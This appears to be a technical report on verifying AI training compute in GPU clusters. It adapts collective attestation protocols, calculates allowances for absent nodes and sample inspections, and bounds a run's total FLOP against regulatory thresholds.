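To avoid the overhead of sending complete logs, a lighter version has each device keep a single bit that records whether any other device has ever been absent. The devices combine their responses into one short code, from which the verifier learns only whether every device was present in every round. In simulation, a round of this version took about 13 seconds with 1,000 devices on slow radio links. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the protocol on a hardware network.

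They accept false alarms from breakdowns, lost messages and network splits, because their priority is never to miss a capture.

### Excluding devices that miss an update

In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017) criticized the DARPA protocol because a single lost heartbeat can make the whole network look compromised and because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of devices. Their protocol, SCAP, later published as SCAPI, replaces the individual heartbeats with a shared secret that changes every period. One device, the leader, generates the new secret, and the others pass it on. To receive it, a device must prove to a neighbor that it knows the current one, so a device that misses a whole period stays locked out. A period may last at most half the time an attacker needs to capture a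 device.

If the leader breaks down, the other devices elect a new one. The owner can add a device at any time by giving it the current secret. In a GPU cluster, the verifier, not the operator, would have to control who gets the secret, since an operator that could readmit its own chips could also readmit chips it had tampered with.

The developers timed SCAP's cryptography and radio links on real microcontrollers and then simulated networks of up to several million stationary devices. The new secret reached 500,000 of them in under 2.3 seconds. Reporting whether the whole network was healthy took about 2 seconds, but listing the healthy devices took more than two and a half minutes. The list is reliable only if attackers have compromised fewer than half of the devices.

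In simulations with up to about 100 moving devices, healthy devices sometimes moved out of range and lost their membership. This first happened after an average of 2.4 days with 60 devices but 65 days with 90, because devices in a denser network come within range of each other more often. Random movement was the main cause of these exclusions, whereas in a GPU cluster the main cause would be broken hardware, so adding chips would increase the number of exclusions.

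*slimIoT* (Ammar, Washha and colleagues, 2018) also excludes devices that miss an update, but the updates come from the verifier. Every device holds a secret value, and twice in each attestation period it mixes in a new random number sent by the verifier. A device that misses one of these numbers can't read later messages.

The devices need to know that the random numbers really come from the verifier. The verifier therefore prepares a chain of keys in reverse order, computing each key from the next with a one-way function F:

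K₁ = F(K₂), K₂ = F(K₃), and so on

One protocol authenticates a message with a key that only the sender knows, then reveals the key shortly afterward. A device that misses one key, K₁, can compute it from a later key, K₂. In the worst simulated run with 50 moving devices, seven missed a key and five of them recovered it this way, which left two false alarms. A device that misses the random number can't recover it.

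slimIoT reports presence and software separately. Each device that answers sets its own bit in a list to 1, even if its software has failed the check, and only devices with approved software contribute to a second report. The verifier can therefore tell an altered device from a missing one. Ammar and colleagues ran the protocol on five real devices and simulated up to 100,000. A full check of 100,000 devices took at most 50 seconds.

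When slimIoT detects that a device is missing, it replaces the group's secrets on all the healthy devices, because an attacker may have the missing device's secrets. In a large GPU cluster, ordinary breakdowns would trigger this replacement dozens of times a day.

### Unknown as a separate result

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018) argue in *PADS* that a silent device is not necessarily compromised, since it may be busy, saving its battery or out of range. But a compromised device may also stay silent to avoid detection, so they give silent devices a third status, "unknown", and let the verifier decide what to do about them.

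All the devices check their own software at the same unpredictable moment. Each one keeps a table with two bits for every device in the network: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. At first, every entry except its own is 11. The device then repeatedly exchanges tables with whichever devices are nearby and combines each received table with its own using a bitwise AND, in which a bit stays 1 only if it is 1 in both tables.

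| | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's table | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| B's table | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| After the exchange | 10 | 10 | 11 |

A and B now each list the other as healthy, and C stays unknown until a device receives a message from it. The network needs no tree or permanent connections, and the verifier can get the result from any device. For 100,000 GPUs, the table would be only 25 kilobytes.

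Ambrosin and colleagues simulated networks of 128 to 16,384 devices. With about 8,200 moving devices, 95% of them had results for 95% of the reachable devices in less than 70 seconds.

In the tested version, all the devices share one secret key, so an attacker who opens a single device can forge reports from any other. Because 00 overrides every other status, one forged entry could also make a healthy device look compromised to the whole network. GPUs avoid the first problem because each has its own key. A verifier could avoid the second by accepting only statuses signed by the chip they describe.

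### Measurements stored for later

In the protocols above, devices prove their condition while others are listening. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, have each device measure its own software on a schedule and store the results until the verifier collects them. A measurement at time t consists of

M = ⟨t, H(memory), MAC_K(t, H(memory))⟩

where H is a hash of the device's memory and MAC_K is an authentication code computed with a secret key K. Only protected code can use the key, so malware can delete a stored measurement but can't forge one. A missing record counts as a sign of malware.

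The device overwrites its oldest records when its storage is full. If it can store n measurements and takes one every T_M minutes, the verifier must collect them at least every n · T_M minutes to avoid losing any.

This rule is harder to apply if a device may interrupt a measurement to do something urgent. Carpent and colleagues point out that malware could interrupt every measurement, or pretend that something else had interrupted it. The verifier then needs outside information to decide which interruptions were justified, much as a treaty verifier needs a custody record to judge a claim that a chip is broken.

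ERASMUS was built on two kinds of hardware. On a development board, handing over stored measurements took 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 286 milliseconds for a new measurement of 10 megabytes of memory. The paper recommends the method for groups of moving devices because collection is so fast, but the method was tested only on single devices.

### Forty protocols compared

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 protocols. Its overview has 41 entries because one protocol appears in two versions. Thirty-one entries return a list that identifies healthy or unhealthy devices, seven return only a yes or no for the group, and three can do either. DARPA combined with SEDA is among the seven. A verifier of GPU clusters would want one of the 34 that can produce a list, because it has to match each missing chip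 to a custody record.

Fewer protocols distinguish a device that doesn't answer from an unhealthy one, which would suit a cluster better. PADS does, but SEDA and two later protocols, SAP and SIMPLE+, treat a silent device as unhealthy. Ahmadi and colleagues also find that 24 of the 40 protocols aim to call a device unhealthy only when its software is in a bad state. The other 16, including SEDA, DARPA, SCAPI and slimIoT, don't. Ahmadi and colleagues write "aim" because most of the protocols have only informal security arguments. When they checked SIMPLE+ formally, its "healthy" verdicts were reliable but its "unhealthy" verdicts weren't.

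Only five of the 40 protocols are designed to show that all devices were healthy at the same moment. The others may check each device at a different time, so malware could move from one device to another and avoid every check. A GPU operator could exploit the same weakness by bringing diverted chips back one at a time for their checks.

The table below compares the six protocols described above.

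| Protocol | How it treats a missing device | Result | Can connections change? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | as compromised | totals, optionally a list of failures | not during a check | 1,000,000 simulated |
| DARPA | as possibly captured | logs, or yes/no in the light version | not during a round | simulation only, 13 seconds for 1,000 |
| SCAP | locks it out | yes/no or a list | yes | several million stationary devices simulated, and about 100 moving ones in separate simulations |
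| slimIoT | locks it out | separate reports on presence and software | yes, if devices stay connected | 5 real, 100,000 simulated |
| PADS | as unknown | list with three statuses | yes | 16,384 simulated |
| ERASMUS | as a gap in its record | history of each device | probably, but untested | single real devices |

### False alarms and repairs in a GPU cluster

None of these six protocols was designed for GPU clusters, so what follows is inference. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has between 29 and 80 hardware failures a day by the estimates used earlier. Suppose the verifier collects DARPA's yes/no result every hour, and each failure makes a node miss at least one heartbeat. If failures arrive at random, the chance of an hour without any is

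e^(−29/24) = 30% or e^(−80/24) = 4%

An honest operator would therefore fail between 70% and 96% of the hourly checks. In practice it would fail nearly all of them, because a single chip away for repair would make every check fail until the verifier removed that chip from the list. The version with complete logs avoids this because the verifier can see which chips were missing.

Locking out absent chips would also create a lot of work for the verifier. If tampering takes at least two hours, SCAP's secret could change once an hour, and a node that reboots in 10 minutes could usually still fetch the new one, provided it kept the current secret through the reboot. If it didn't, the verifier would have to readmit it. Meta's elastic training system reboots a replica of 8,192 GPUs after each failure, so at 80 failures a day the verifier would have to readmit about 655,000 GPUs daily.

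Longer absences are a more basic problem. Ibrahim and colleagues say that opening a chip to extract its secrets takes several hours to weeks. GPU repairs can take days, so a chip that comes back from repair may have been away long enough for somebody to tamper with it. No heartbeat interval can distinguish repair from tampering, and showing where the chip was requires a custody record.

HolA, one of the protocols Ahmadi and colleagues compare, has a more suitable rule. When a device misses an attestation, its neighbors start sending it heartbeats, and they treat it as captured only if it stays silent for as long as a capture would take. If that time were six hours, a 10-minute restart would not raise an alarm, and the verifier would ask for a custody record only after absences of six hours or more.

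Even this rule would miss most diversions, because an operator doesn't need to open a GPU to misuse it. The operator could unplug a node for five hours, train an undeclared model on it and plug it back in, so short absences would still have to count toward the absence allowance. DARPA's threat model could exclude attackers who only block devices, because blocking would expose them, but a GPU operator can block a chip openly and call it broken.

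Heartbeats that arrive on time are also weak evidence of a chip's location, because a GPU on another continent could easily answer within a 15-second acceptance window.

### Ten billion checks

If each of 100,000 GPUs checked a signed heartbeat from every other GPU, one round would need

100,000 × 99,999 ≈ 10 billion checks

The servers' ordinary processors could probably manage 100,000 checks each, but the operator controls them, so the checks would have to run on the security processors inside the GPUs. Those are likely to be much slower. At an assumed 100 checks a second, a round would take about 17 minutes.

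GPUs in a data center have little need to watch each other. Small devices do so because the verifier may not contact them for days, whereas a data center normally has a permanent connection. The verifier can challenge each GPU itself, which takes 100,000 checks per round instead of 10 billion. Combining reports in a tree is also unnecessary. It saves a lot of time on a 20-kilobit-per-second radio link, but if each GPU's report is 5 kilobytes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry all 100,000 in under a second. The verifier would then have every chip's own signature instead of a total.

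### Covering a network outage

Stored measurements are the most useful part of this work for GPU clusters. Without them, if the link between a data center and the verifier failed for a day, the verifier would have a 24-hour attestation gap for every chip. If each GPU signed a report every 10 minutes and kept the last 144, the verifier could collect the whole day's reports afterward. At 5 kilobytes each, the reports would take up 720 kilobytes per GPU and 72 gigabytes for 100,000 GPUs, which the same connection could transfer in about a minute.

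The reports would also help explain why some GPUs in the cluster had gone missing. A GPU cut off by a broken switch would return with a complete set of reports, while one that had lost power would have a gap. If the operator had declared a GPU dead but its reports continued, the declaration was false. The operator could delete the reports to hide this, so the verifier should treat missing reports as unexplained. ERASMUS treats them as proof of cheating, but the verifier couldn't do that here because a GPU without power can't measure anything.

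Current GPU attestation would need changes to support this, because reports depend on a fresh random number from the verifier, which can't send one during an outage. The GPU would need either a protected clock or a counter that the operator can't turn back, plus a schedule that runs without authorization from the host.

Even a complete set of reports would show only that the GPU was running approved firmware. The operator could disconnect the verifier, move some GPUs to another building for the day and return them with their records intact. If each report included the operation counter suggested for restarts, it would at least show how much computing a GPU did during the outage.

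## Calculating how many members may be missing

To set an absence allowance, a verifier needs to know how many nodes would be missing if the operator were honest. No published scheme for GPU clusters appears to set such an allowance, so the calculation below is original. It combines published failure rates with assumptions about repairs.

### Removals and time away

If 20 nodes leave a cluster every day and each returns after 14 days, the nodes missing today are the ones that left during the past 14 days, 280 in all. This is an example of *Little's law*, a result about queues that John Little proved in 1961:

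average number absent = average removals per day × average days away

The law concerns long-run averages, so individual repair times can vary. If half of the 20 nodes came back after 7 days and the other half after 21, the average would still be 280.

These numbers come from a cluster of 12,500 nodes, or 100,000 GPUs.

1. Suppose the cluster has 80 failures a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 node-days, as Salpekar and colleagues estimate.

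2. Suppose a quarter of the failures remove a node for repair. The cluster then loses 20 nodes a day.

3. Suppose a repair takes 14 days on average. The number absent is then 20 × 14 = 280 nodes, or 2.2% of the cluster.

The calculation assumes that spares keep 12,500 nodes in service. If the 12,500 include the absent nodes, which can't fail again while they are out of service, the average falls slightly, to 274.

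The other 60 failures a day end in a restart or a reboot. If each one makes a node absent for half an hour, they add about one absent node on average. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that returning a failed node to service on the Delta supercomputer took 0.3 hours on average, but that a reset could take up to 48 hours because operators first let other jobs on the node finish. If all 60 failures took 48 hours each, they would add an average of 120 absent nodes. A failed synchronous job has already stopped, so its operator has less reason to delay the reset.

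### Random variation and changes in the failure rate

If nodes fail independently, the number of missing nodes follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 280, the standard deviation is about 17 nodes, and the count would stay between roughly 247 and 313 about 95% of the time.

Real failures are not fully independent. Two nodes accounted for five of the ten GPU failures with error codes in *From Detection to Recovery*. Repeated failures of one node don't much increase the variation in how many nodes are missing, since a node can't be absent twice at once, but faults that remove several nodes together do. If nodes left and returned in groups of nine, about the size of a 72-GPU rack, the standard deviation would be √(280 × 9), or about 50.

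The average would also rise if technicians had to remove a whole rack for every fault, which could happen with the rack-sized systems that Kokolis and colleagues expect. With 20 removals a day and 14-day repairs, 280 of the cluster's 1,389 racks would be out for repair, along with a fifth of its GPUs.

Changes in the failure rate affect the number of absent nodes much more than chance does. On one of Meta's research clusters, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year. With the same assumptions about repairs, the example cluster would have 109 absent nodes (0.9%) at the lower rate and 766 (6.1%) at the higher one. A verifier that expected 280 absent nodes and counted 400 could rule out chance but not a bad batch of parts, because 400 is seven standard deviations above what it would expect at the normal failure rate.

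The figure of 766 may be too high. Some of Meta's surges came from a driver bug and from file system problems, which don't require sending hardware to the vendor. In a month with such a surge, a smaller share of failures than usual would probably remove a node.

### Repair times and removal shares

The two assumptions about repairs are less well supported than the failure rate, so the table shows the average number of absent nodes under other repair assumptions, keeping 80 failures a day.

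| Share of failures that remove a node | 3 days away | 14 days away | 42 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 (0.2%) | 112 (0.9%) | 336 (2.7%) |
| 25% | 60 (0.5%) | 280 (2.2%) | 840 (6.7%) |
| 77% | 185 (1.5%) | 862 (6.9%) | 2,587 (21%) |

The result varies by a factor of more than 100. The 77% is an upper limit. It is the share of ByteDance's failures in *Leto* that restarting on the same machines didn't resolve.

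Few companies publish repair times. Lambda, which sells GPU servers, tells customers that repairs typically take 7 to 14 business days, or 2 to 6 weeks if the hardware has to go to the manufacturer. The assumed 14 days is within both ranges. A large operator with its own technicians and a stock of parts would probably be faster. Arfeen and colleagues assumed three to five days in their simulation.

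The much shorter times in Microsoft's *SIGMA* are for recycling a faulty node, which does not require repairing its original hardware. The average fell from 55.5 hours in March 2025 to about 5 hours in August, assuming replacement hardware was always available. The software moves the virtual machine to a healthy host and leaves the broken host to a repair team, whose work depends on outside servicing schedules. A node's name can therefore be back in the cluster within hours while its original chips are still missing. A verifier has to time absences by device key, because times based on node names would be far too short.

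The same paper reports that the share of available accelerators rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last, so the unavailable share fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. The example's 2.2% is far below this cluster's initial unavailable share and close to what it achieved after months of reliability work.

Estimates of the removal share depend on what the operator counts as a failure. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes a service with about 150 replicas of various models, most of them running on eight GPUs or fewer. The service had 46 restarts a day, most of which left the GPUs usable. That is about 300 restarts per 1,000 replica-days, nearly 50 times the failure rate assumed for the example cluster. Multiplying the removal share from one kind of log by the failure rate from another could therefore give a badly wrong answer.

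Counting removals directly avoids this problem. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of hosts crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst month. The main causes were failures of the board that holds the GPUs and, less often, of the links between GPUs. In most of these cases, the vendor had to make the repair. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a much lower figure from Delta, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. The table below applies these figures to the example cluster, assuming that each node has eight GPUs and that removed hardware is away for 14 days.

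| Basis | Removals per 1,000 node-days | Absent nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Example cluster | 1.6 | 280 |
| IBM, worst month | 1.7 | 292 |
| IBM, average month | 0.7 | 117 |
| GPU replacements on Delta | 0.1 | 17 |

The example is therefore closer to a bad month at IBM than to a normal one. IBM's figure includes crashes from faulty memory modules, which its own staff could fix fairly quickly, but leaves out dead GPUs that didn't crash the host. Delta's figure counts only replaced GPUs and comes from a university machine where most jobs used a single GPU, so it is probably too low for a training cluster.

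IBM keeps about 10% of its nodes as a buffer so that it can always restart a job at full size. Healthy spares can attest, so a buffer like this doesn't justify a 10% absence allowance, though an operator could cite it to argue for one.

No operator of a large training cluster appears to have published both the number of nodes that leave for repair and the time each chip stays away. A verifier could collect this data itself by timing each absence from a chip's last valid report to its next one. At 20 removals a day, it would record about 1,800 absences in three months. It could not tell from this data whether the missing nodes were broken or diverted, because Little's law holds in both cases.

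### Limits on absence

The table compares several rules for the example cluster. "Normal" means 80 failures a day, and "worst" means 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days.

| Rule | False alarms for an honest operator | What a violator could keep |
|---|---|---|
| At most 331 nodes absent at any moment (2.65%) | About 0.1% of checks in a normal month, nearly all in the worst | 51 nodes on average |
| At most 849 nodes absent at any moment (6.8%) | Rare even in the worst month | 569 nodes on average |
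| At most 224,000 absent node-hours a month | Rare in a normal month, certain in the worst | 31 nodes all month, or 933 for one day |
| No chip away for more than 30 days | About two nodes a day, if repair times vary widely | Any number of nodes, if it rotates them |
| A custody record for every absence longer than a day | About 73 a year, if 1% of records contain mistakes | Nodes with convincing false records, and short absences |

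The lower percentage limit is three standard deviations above the number of absent nodes expected in a normal month, and the higher limit is three above the number expected in the worst month. Under the lower limit, an honest operator would fail attestation for weeks whenever its hardware failure rate rose. The higher limit avoids this, but in a normal month it would let an operator leave out 569 healthy nodes with 4,552 GPUs, enough for a violation of the size that Baker and colleagues want to detect.

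A violator could keep this allowance permanently, because each check compares only the current number of missing nodes with the limit, regardless of how long a node has been away or how often the operator has used the same excuse. The operator also learns of real failures before the verifier does, so when those failures bring the count close to the limit, it can return a few diverted nodes to the cluster and take them out again later.

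A monthly budget measures absences in node-hours. In a normal month, an honest operator would use 280 × 720 = 201,600 node-hours, with a standard deviation of about 7,600. Random variation partly cancels out over a month, so the budget can be tighter than a limit on each moment. But the operator could use all the spare hours at once by removing 933 nodes, which hold almost 7,500 GPUs. The budget therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the number of nodes absent at any moment.

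A time limit for each chip prevents an operator from calling the same node broken forever. If repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 14 days, 12% of repairs take longer than the 30-day limit, which causes the two false alarms a day. The operator can get around the limit by returning a diverted node on day 29 and declaring another one broken. To keep 28 nodes diverted for a year, it would have to make about 340 false claims instead of 28. The limit is useful mainly because each extra claim gives an inspector another chance to catch the operator.

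Requiring a custody record for every absence of a day or more has a similar effect. A violator would have to put something in a sealed container or name a vendor that will confirm receipt. Most honest mistakes would be clerical, and the operator could correct them without a visit. Shorter absences would need no record, so they would still have to count toward the monthly budget.

An allowance based on the operator's own history may seem fairer because clusters differ so much, but the operator could raise it by over-reporting absences. Suppose the rule allows last quarter's reported average plus 10%. An operator with a steady 280 failed nodes that uses its full allowance every quarter could report 308 absent nodes, then 339, 373 and 410. After a year it would have 130 healthy nodes, or 1,040 GPUs, outside the cluster, and no single quarter would have looked unusual. The rule would also give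 an honest operator a smaller allowance for fixing the cause of its failures.

A verifier could avoid both problems by using data from several unrelated operators with the same chips. If it used the operator's own history, it could count only failures that an inspector or a vendor had confirmed.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose 28 of the 280 absent nodes are false claims, so 224 healthy GPUs are working elsewhere. The verifier picks some of the 280 at random and inspects them. The chance that the first one is honest is 252/280. If it is, 251 of the remaining 279 are honest, and so on. For a sample of 22, the chance of finding no false claim is

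252/280 × 251/279 × … × 231/259 ≈ 0.09

The chance of finding at least one is therefore 91%. A simpler estimate, 1 − 0.9²², gives 90%. In general, if d of N claims are false, a sample of n finds at least one with probability

P = 1 − [(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

The table shows the smallest sample that gives at least a 90% chance when 280 nodes are absent.

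| False claims | GPUs diverted | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 448 | 11 |
| 28 | 224 | 22 |
| 14 | 112 | 42 |
| 5 | 40 | 103 |
| 1 | 8 | 252 |

Detecting a small diversion in one inspection requires a large sample, but the verifier can inspect small samples repeatedly instead. If five claims are false, inspecting 22 nodes gives a 34% chance of finding at least one. If the operator keeps five nodes diverted and the verifier draws a new sample of 22 every two weeks, the chance rises to 92% after six rounds.

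Inspections also make a high limit on missing nodes less dangerous. If the operator filled the 849-node limit with 280 real failures and 569 false claims, three inspections would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false claim. The verifier could therefore set the limit high enough for an honest operator's worst month and rely on inspections to deter abuse.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses similar reasoning to decide how many of an operator's chips to inspect, whether or not they are broken. In that proposal, each chip occasionally saves a hash of the model weights in its memory, and one saved hash from a forbidden training run is enough to expose that run. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Detecting a run about 50 times smaller would take about 3,000.

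If 2.2% of the cluster is missing, 60 random inspections across all chips would cover only one or two absent ones, so the verifier should sample claimed failures separately. The saved hashes may also be unreadable on a dead chip. Shavit suggests that chips could instead send each hash to a server the verifier trusts, where it would survive the chip's failure.

Inspecting 22 nodes every two weeks means inspecting about 570 nodes a year, which contain almost 4,600 GPUs. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the example cluster would need about five inspectors. They would do some of their work at vendors' repair centers, since a random sample of absent nodes will include some that have left the site.

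### What an inspector has to establish

An operator could show the inspector someone else's broken hardware, so the inspector also needs to check where it came from. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors match each chip's unique identifier and count the chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could forge serial numbers, and suggest using them as a first screen, followed by cryptographic attestation of a chip that is switched on. A dead chip cannot perform this attestation, so the inspector has to rely on the photographs or tag in its custody record.

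The inspector also has to find out whether the chip has been idle since it stopped reporting, which matters more than whether it is really broken. Up to 15% of Meta's lemon nodes may have passed every test. If 15% of honestly reported nodes showed no fault, a sample of 22 would contain at least one such node 97% of the time, so a verifier that treated every working node as a false claim would accuse honest operators in nearly every round. A working GPU that has been in a sealed container since it stopped reporting has not trained anything. It can also attest, which makes it easier to identify than a dead one.

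Conversely, a broken chip may not have been idle, since an operator could use a healthy GPU for two weeks and damage it shortly before an inspection. The date on the seal limits how much work this can hide. If the operator must seal a node within 24 hours of its last valid report, the node's eight GPUs can do at most 192 GPU-hours of unobserved work before it is sealed. A node that stays in its rack can't go into a container, so the verifier would need another way to show that it was idle, such as a power meter.

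Inspectors should give the operator as little warning as possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspecting at short notice and at random times, and using chip identifiers to choose a random sample. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Meeting that deadline could show that a chip had not gone abroad, but the owner would still have plenty of time to fetch one from another building in the same city. To check claimed failures, inspectors could secure the storage area before naming the 22 nodes they want to see.

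An operator that can't produce one of those nodes may have an innocent explanation, such as a lost shipment. Such losses should be rare, and the carrier's records could support the operator's account. If the operator has no such evidence, the verifier could presume a violation, as it could for an overdue chip.

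## Calculating a run's total compute from changing membership

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. Some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, so a verifier has to convert its record of which chips were present into a number of operations. No published scheme appears to do this from attested membership records, so the bound below and the arithmetic based on it are original.

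### Current and proposed thresholds

The main threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as in force that September. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The threshold dates from 2023. Tens of models were about to pass it in April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

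The revoked US order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward it. The AI Act probably does count fine-tuning, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. These four would forbid training above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, with licensing or monitoring starting as low as 10²² FLOP. Two would also forbid speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the speed of about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. A verifier can check a speed limit using only the current list of chips, but checking a limit on total compute requires the list for every moment of the run.

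Existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

### Deriving an upper bound

A chip with a peak speed of H FLOP per second can do at most H × t operations in t seconds. The list of chips doesn't change during a membership epoch, so the verifier can add the members' peak speeds and multiply by the length of the epoch. The sum over all epochs is the most that the job's members could have done while they were training. Two further terms cover chips that the operator has enrolled with the verifier but that are not training:

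C_max = Σ Pₖ·Lₖ + Σ Qⱼ·rⱼ + Σ Hᵢ·aᵢ

- Pₖ is the combined peak speed of the chips working on the job in epoch k, and Lₖ is how long they train.
- Qⱼ is the combined peak speed of a group of chips that are present but not training, because they are restarting or waiting as spares, and rⱼ is how long they wait.
- Hᵢ is the peak speed of an absent chip i, and aᵢ is how long it is absent.

If the verifier knows only the list, the three terms add up to the peak speed of every enrolled chip multiplied by the length of the run. Dividing the total into terms is useful when other evidence can reduce one of them. If a broken chip is in a sealed container, the verifier can stop counting its time from the date on the seal. If a power probe shows that a spare was idle, the verifier can exclude that time too.

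The bound covers enrolled chips only. An operator that trains on chips the verifier has never heard of can exceed it by any amount.

### A run of three epochs

In the earlier example of epoch records, node B3 failed and its replica restarted with spare S1 in its place. The table counts node-seconds (one node for one second).

| | Epoch 7 (6,000 s) | Epoch 8 (600 s) | Epoch 9 (6,000 s) | Node-seconds |
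|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the job | 12 nodes | 8 nodes | 12 nodes | 148,800 |
| Restarting | none | 3 nodes | none | 1,800 |
| Waiting as a spare | 1 node | 1 node | none | 6,600 |
| Absent | none | 1 node | 1 node | 6,600 |

Suppose each node has eight H100s. An H100's peak for 16-bit numbers is 0.989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a node's is 7.912 × 10¹⁵. This is the "dense" peak, which leaves out a faster mode that skips some zeros. The three terms are then:

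- training: 148,800 × 7.912 × 10¹⁵ = 1.1773 × 10²¹ FLOP
- restarting or waiting: 8,400 × 7.912 × 10¹⁵ = 0.0665 × 10²¹ FLOP
- absent: 6,600 × 7.912 × 10¹⁵ = 0.0522 × 10²¹ FLOP

The bound is 1.296 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is also what 13 nodes could do in 12,600 seconds. If the operator sealed B3 as soon as it failed, and probes showed that the waiting nodes were idle, only the training term would remain and the bound would fall by 9%.

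### Peak speed, utilization and number formats

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers how to estimate the same total. One method uses the formula

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed and U the *utilization*, the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. If the number of chips changes, the developer can apply the formula to each period and add the results. This is an epoch sum without the signatures.

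An estimate needs the utilization U because chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak speed. A safe bound leaves U out because the operator controls the software that determines it, and usually measures it too. Baker and colleagues give a possible range from less than 1% to about 90%. An operator that achieved 45% but reported 30% would understate its run's compute by a third. Software can't push a chip past its peak speed, so a bound based on that speed doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

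However, the bound can be far above the true total. In one example, the European Commission estimates that a model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 50% utilization. The bound for the same GPU-hours is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The peak depends on the format of the numbers, because a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists an A100's peaks as 19.5 × 10¹² operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 × 10¹² for 16-bit numbers and 624 × 10¹² for 8-bit integers. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so a run that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in half the time.

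To get a safe bound, the verifier therefore has to assume the job used the fastest format the chip supports, unless it can check which format was used. Kimpson and colleagues argue that a secret frontier training run would very likely use 16-bit numbers, because training a large model from scratch with 8-bit integers isn't practical. Their argument doesn't cover 8-bit floating-point numbers, which some developers use. The calculations below use the 16-bit peak speed, and the totals would double if the operator trained at twice that speed.

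The verifier also needs a trustworthy figure for the chips' peak speed. Baker and colleagues warn that a vendor could understate this speed to help an operator, especially one in the same country. They suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips or scanning their layout.

### What 280 absent nodes could compute

The example cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 280 absent nodes on average. If they were all secretly working, their 2,240 GPUs could do the following in 90 days:

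2,240 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40% utilization, the total would be 0.69 × 10²⁵, below the EU threshold. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of nodes, including the 51 and 569 that a violator could keep, on average, under the lower and higher limits on absence calculated earlier.

| Nodes diverted | Share of cluster | 90 days at peak (FLOP) | 90 days at 40% (FLOP) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% |
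|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.2% | 0.17 × 10²⁵ | 0.07 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 51 | 0.4% | 0.31 × 10²⁵ | 0.13 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| 280 | 2.2% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.69 × 10²⁵ | 131 days |
| 569 | 4.6% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 days |
| 12,500 | 100% | 77 × 10²⁵ | 31 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 days |

A small percentage of the cluster matters because the threshold is fixed and the cluster is very large. At 40% utilization, the whole cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so about 3% of it can do so in 90 days. If the cluster grew tenfold and the threshold stayed the same, 0.3% would be enough.

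The compute threshold determines how many absent nodes the verifier can leave unexplained. At peak speed, 162 nodes could do just under 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so to rule out a hidden run of that size, the verifier can leave at most 162 nodes unexplained on average over that period. An honest cluster with 280 broken nodes would exceed this limit. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would lower the limit to 16 nodes.

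Custody records solve much of this problem. If the operator seals each broken node within 24 hours, it goes unobserved for at most one day instead of an average of 14. This reduces the absent term for 90 days from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to about 0.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Restart gaps can add far more unchecked compute. Excusing the whole cluster from attestation for a 10-minute restart every 50 minutes would leave 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP unchecked over 90 days at peak throughput, which is 15 times the EU threshold. Excusing only the failed node would leave about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP unchecked.

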